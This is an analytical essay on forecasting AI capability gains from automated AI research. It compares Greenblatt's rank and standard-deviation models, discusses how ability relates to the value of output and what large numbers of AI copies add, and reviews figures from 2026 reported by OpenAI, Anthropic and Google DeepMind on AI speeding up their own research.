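In the rank model, each step improves a system's rank among human professionals 20-fold, so the 1,000th best becomes the 50th best. Beyond first place, the scale uses imaginary populations, so a further tenfold improvement is like being the best on ten Earths. Six steps improve the rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million. Greenblatt assumes that the AI systems start about level with the 10th best human in AI research and the 100th best in other research fields. After six steps, they would match the best human on 6.4 million Earths in AI research and on 640,000 Earths in the other fields.

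In the standard-deviation model, each step adds about 1.2 standard deviations, so six steps add 7.2. In a field of 2 million people, a system that starts one standard deviation below the best person ends about 11 above the median. Under a normal distribution, one person in 5×10²⁷ is that good, and finding one would take more than 10²¹ Earths, each with 2 million people in the field.

The table follows both models for a research field of 2 million people other than AI research.

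| Tenfold steps | Rank model: one person in | Rank model: standard deviations above the median | Standard-deviation model: standard deviations above the median | Standard-deviation model: one person in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 8 million | 5.2 | 6.4 | 13 billion |
| 4 | 3.2 billion | 6.2 | 8.8 | 1.5×10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 1.3 trillion | 7.1 | 11.2 | 5×10²⁸ |

(Greenblatt rounds 11.2 to 11. This far out, the missing 0.2 changes the rarity tenfold.)

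The rank model is equivalent to the best-of-N law for normal samples. Each step is like choosing the best from a population 20 times as large, so the gain in ability shrinks from step to step. In the standard-deviation model, the gain stays the same, as if the whole distribution moved.

Either way, the improvement in quality compares well with plain sampling. Drawing ten times as many samples from a fixed model adds 0.73 of the model's own standard deviations when starting from N = 100, and 0.44 when starting from a million. If the model's standard deviation is half the human one, those gains are only 0.37 and 0.22 human standard deviations. Even the last two steps of the rank model each add more than 0.4 human standard deviations, and they also bring extra copies and speed.

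### The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations

Greenblatt's figure comes mostly from tests that people also take. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and beat it by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics competition. Greenblatt guesses that each had about ten times the effective compute of its predecessor, at least in reinforcement learning. These gaps fit a constant gain in standard deviations better than a constant gain in rank.

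Two rougher comparisons give higher estimates. People with brains 12% larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests, which extrapolates to between 3 and 6 standard deviations for a tenfold increase in training compute, depending on how brain size corresponds to compute. The training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests 2 to 4, though Greenblatt notes that Go programs seem to have crossed the human range more slowly than the upper figure would predict. Greenblatt gives more weight to machine learning's past record than to the brain comparison, because he expects automated research to continue that record at least initially, but the brain comparison still raises his estimate somewhat.

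The main argument against the rank model also comes from Go. Greenblatt thinks that the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths, and might beat the best from any number of them. That program would have perhaps 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first programs to beat the human champion. Under the rank model, an increase of three orders of magnitude would match the best human from only 8,000 Earths, but an increase of seven would match the best from 1.3 billion. The argument is therefore strong only if the true increase is near the low end of that range, or if no number of Earths would produce a human who could match the program.

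Greenblatt prefers the standard-deviation model overall but suspects it predicts too much progress around the level of the best humans, where the rank model may be more accurate.

Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than usual and says that 1.2 means little more than "a bit above 1", with huge error bars. The calculation also mixes standard deviations among everyone who takes a test with standard deviations within a profession, which are different units. And because brains have physical limits, human ability probably can't be more than 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median of a profession. Eleven standard deviations is therefore probably an extrapolation beyond the human range rather than the ability of a very rare person.

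As a check, Greenblatt extrapolates from the rate of progress over time. Suppose AI systems took two years to progress from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, a gap of about 3 standard deviations. If automation then produced five years of progress in one year, the systems would improve by two and a half times that gap, or 7.5 standard deviations. This is close to the 7.2 estimated from effective compute, but the agreement is weak support because every input is a guess.

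### Ability and value

Ability 6 standard deviations beyond the best human could be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on the task. If ability is normally distributed and a researcher's output is worth e^x, where x is ability in standard deviations above the median, then the value of output is lognormal. The best of 2 million people would produce about 150 times as much value as the median person. A system at 7.1 standard deviations, where the rank model ends, would produce 8 times as much as the best person, and a system at 11 would produce 400 times as much. On an exam where the best people already get full marks, neither system would score higher than they do.

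*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Albert Einstein as an example to argue for steep returns to ability. In 1905, Einstein explained Brownian motion, proposed light quanta and published special relativity. According to the paper, he was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more. If so, small gains in ability near that level would greatly increase what an AI system could accomplish.

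Readers of the post raised several good objections. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, so someone only slightly more able than everyone else can build up a long list of discoveries. Einstein may also have stood out more for creativity, or for a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, than for general intelligence. Another commenter argued that if Einstein-level ability still had such effects, a world with far more scientists should have seen many more such years. It may not have because the easy discoveries had already been made.

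Scientists' output is very unequal. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so about 60% have only one and the tail probability has an exponent α near 1. For papers with more than 100 citations, Newman's survey of power laws gives an α of about 2 for the number of citations. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that output depends on the product of several factors, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight such factors would produce about 25 times as much. Multiplying many independent factors tends to give a lognormal distribution, so modest and roughly normal differences in each skill could produce a heavy tail in results.

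For job performance more generally, the best-known evidence is O'Boyle and Aguinis's *The Best and the Rest* (2012). They examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, with 633,263 people in all, and concluded that individual performance follows a power law and not a normal distribution. But many skewed distributions would fit such data better than a normal curve does, including the lognormal and the exponential. Spain and colleagues (2017) reviewed the methods for telling them apart in *Is Individual Job Performance Distributed According to a Power Law?*

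Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) object that counts of awards, publications or election wins record rare results, often among people who have already passed a severe selection. They argue that measures of workers' behaviour, taken across everyone in a job, are much closer to a normal distribution. Both sides may be right, since one measures results and the other behaviour. The same dispute would arise over an AI that does research, because its experiments might be only slightly better designed than a person's while its discoveries might be worth many times as much.

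Greenblatt has the impression that returns are also heavy-tailed inside AI companies, where the best research scientists seem to get far more out of a given amount of computation than the median scientist. That would suggest that returns don't diminish immediately beyond the human range, though they might soon afterwards.

Heavy-tailed results can also come from luck. If a few people produce most of the great results because of lasting ability, matching them takes a better AI model. But if everyone's projects have heavy-tailed payoffs and a few happen to succeed, more attempts help even if the model's ability stays the same. Data on who has produced what can separate the two causes only if it includes repeated results from the same people.

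### Many AI researchers

Some forecasts rely on the number of AI researchers as well as their quality. Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies that each work at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers nearly as good as the best humans. After six steps, this becomes 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year because of better chips, larger investments and better algorithms. Another decade at that rate would let developers run 10 billion copies of a system for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

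If each copy were just another independent sample from the same distribution, adding copies would improve the best result only modestly. The best of 10 billion samples from a normal distribution is only 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and going from a thousand researchers to a million raises the best of their ideas from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. The case for large returns therefore requires researchers to build on one another's results, as in the growth models of Kortum and Jones.

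*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes that case for AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers pick the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips.

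Eth and Davidson compare past gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computation needed to run an image-recognition system at a fixed level of accuracy fell 18-fold. They find that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, and conclude that the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce much more advanced ones within months. Their estimate is uncertain because the number of researchers is only a rough measure of effort, and the researchers also had more computation for experiments every year.

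*From AGI to ASI* is more doubtful about the value of sheer numbers. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. More copies of a system don't make any one of them more intelligent, but together they might form a more intelligent organisation, just as a research institute can solve problems beyond any of its members. Human organisations benefit from the variety of their specialists, though, and it is an open question how far copies of one language model, given different prompts, can benefit in the same way. Still, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. By their standard, a superintelligent system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten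 years on a single problem.

### Experiments and evaluation

An idea about AI training is of little use until someone tests it, and copies that produce ideas faster have to share the same chips for their experiments. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into waiting for experiments, and suppose that AI researchers do everything else k times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

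1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

With k = 50, the speed-up is 8.5 if experiments take 10% of the time and 1.96 if they take half. In the second case, even faster thinking could not raise the speed-up above 2.

Eth and Davidson treat limited computation for experiments and the months needed to train each new model as the two major obstacles to their scenario. They expect both to slow progress without necessarily stopping it, because better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need. A better researcher may also need fewer experiments. Adding mediocre researchers doesn't reduce that need, and if they can't tell which of their ideas deserve an experiment, they will mostly add to the backlog.

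A dispute over *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about how AI might develop, also concerns the choice of which ideas to test. In one passage, a fictional company's AI system is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but matches the company's 25th-percentile scientist in "research taste", the judgement of what to study next. The passage cites *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the study in which only about 200 of 4,000 ideas were not duplicates.

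Davies argues in *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3* that the study doesn't support the passage. Human judges found the AI ideas more novel but less feasible than those of expert researchers, and the study did not test whether any of the ideas worked. The language model was also unreliable at picking the ideas people ranked highest, so generating more of them would not help much. Davies adds that people had chosen the topics, and that choosing them is perhaps half of the difficulty.

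Davies is right that the study does not establish the forecast, but the forecast concerns a future system, and no test of a 2024 model could have shown what its successors would do. The study can at most indicate the starting point, and the 2024 model did rather well on novelty. The criticism is more damaging to the idea of reaching expert level by sampling alone, because duplicates reduce the effective number of samples and an unreliable judge loses much of the benefit of those that remain.

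Judgement may have improved since. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, though the article doesn't make clear whether the score counts only wins over the human or also ties. If it counts only wins, a human taking the better of two independent choices would score about the same, since the best of N beats a single draw N/(N + 1) of the time. An advantage of that size is useful at every step of a long project, but it is much smaller than the advantage of the best of 2 million.

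### What the laboratories report

Three companies published figures in 2026 on how much AI speeds up their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff's agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had grown too. Planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

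Success rates also rose. In a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Longer tasks also needed more supervision. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

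Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index that grades tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy. An obvious weakness is that Claude graded its own contribution, although a constant bias alone would not explain such a steep rise.

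AI can lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed in August that its research was significantly faster with AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. By the formula for projects, a speed-up below 2 means more than half of the original time remains, either in work AI doesn't do or in work it does slowly.

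Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. By late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their faster release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google released four versions between 13 October and 18 November, but more frequent releases do not necessarily mean that capability is improving faster, and an executive's explanation is weaker evidence than a measured trend. Both accounts could be true if the gains from self-improvement were recent or if they mainly shortened the work between a trained model and its release.

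All these figures are evidence that AI labour is becoming useful in research, and OpenAI's show that developers are willing to pay for a great deal of it. But they provide very little information about the returns to sampling. The 3.1 agent-workdays could be three agents attempting the same problem or three agents doing unrelated tasks, and the returns grow quite differently with the number of agents in the two cases. The 46% success rate isn't enough to estimate the returns either. With a perfect check, a second independent attempt at every task would raise it to 71% if all tasks were equally hard, and to a lower figure if the agents always fail at some tasks and always succeed at others. To estimate the returns, a laboratory would have to give many agents the same research question, record every attempt including the failures, and measure how much the best result improved the next model.
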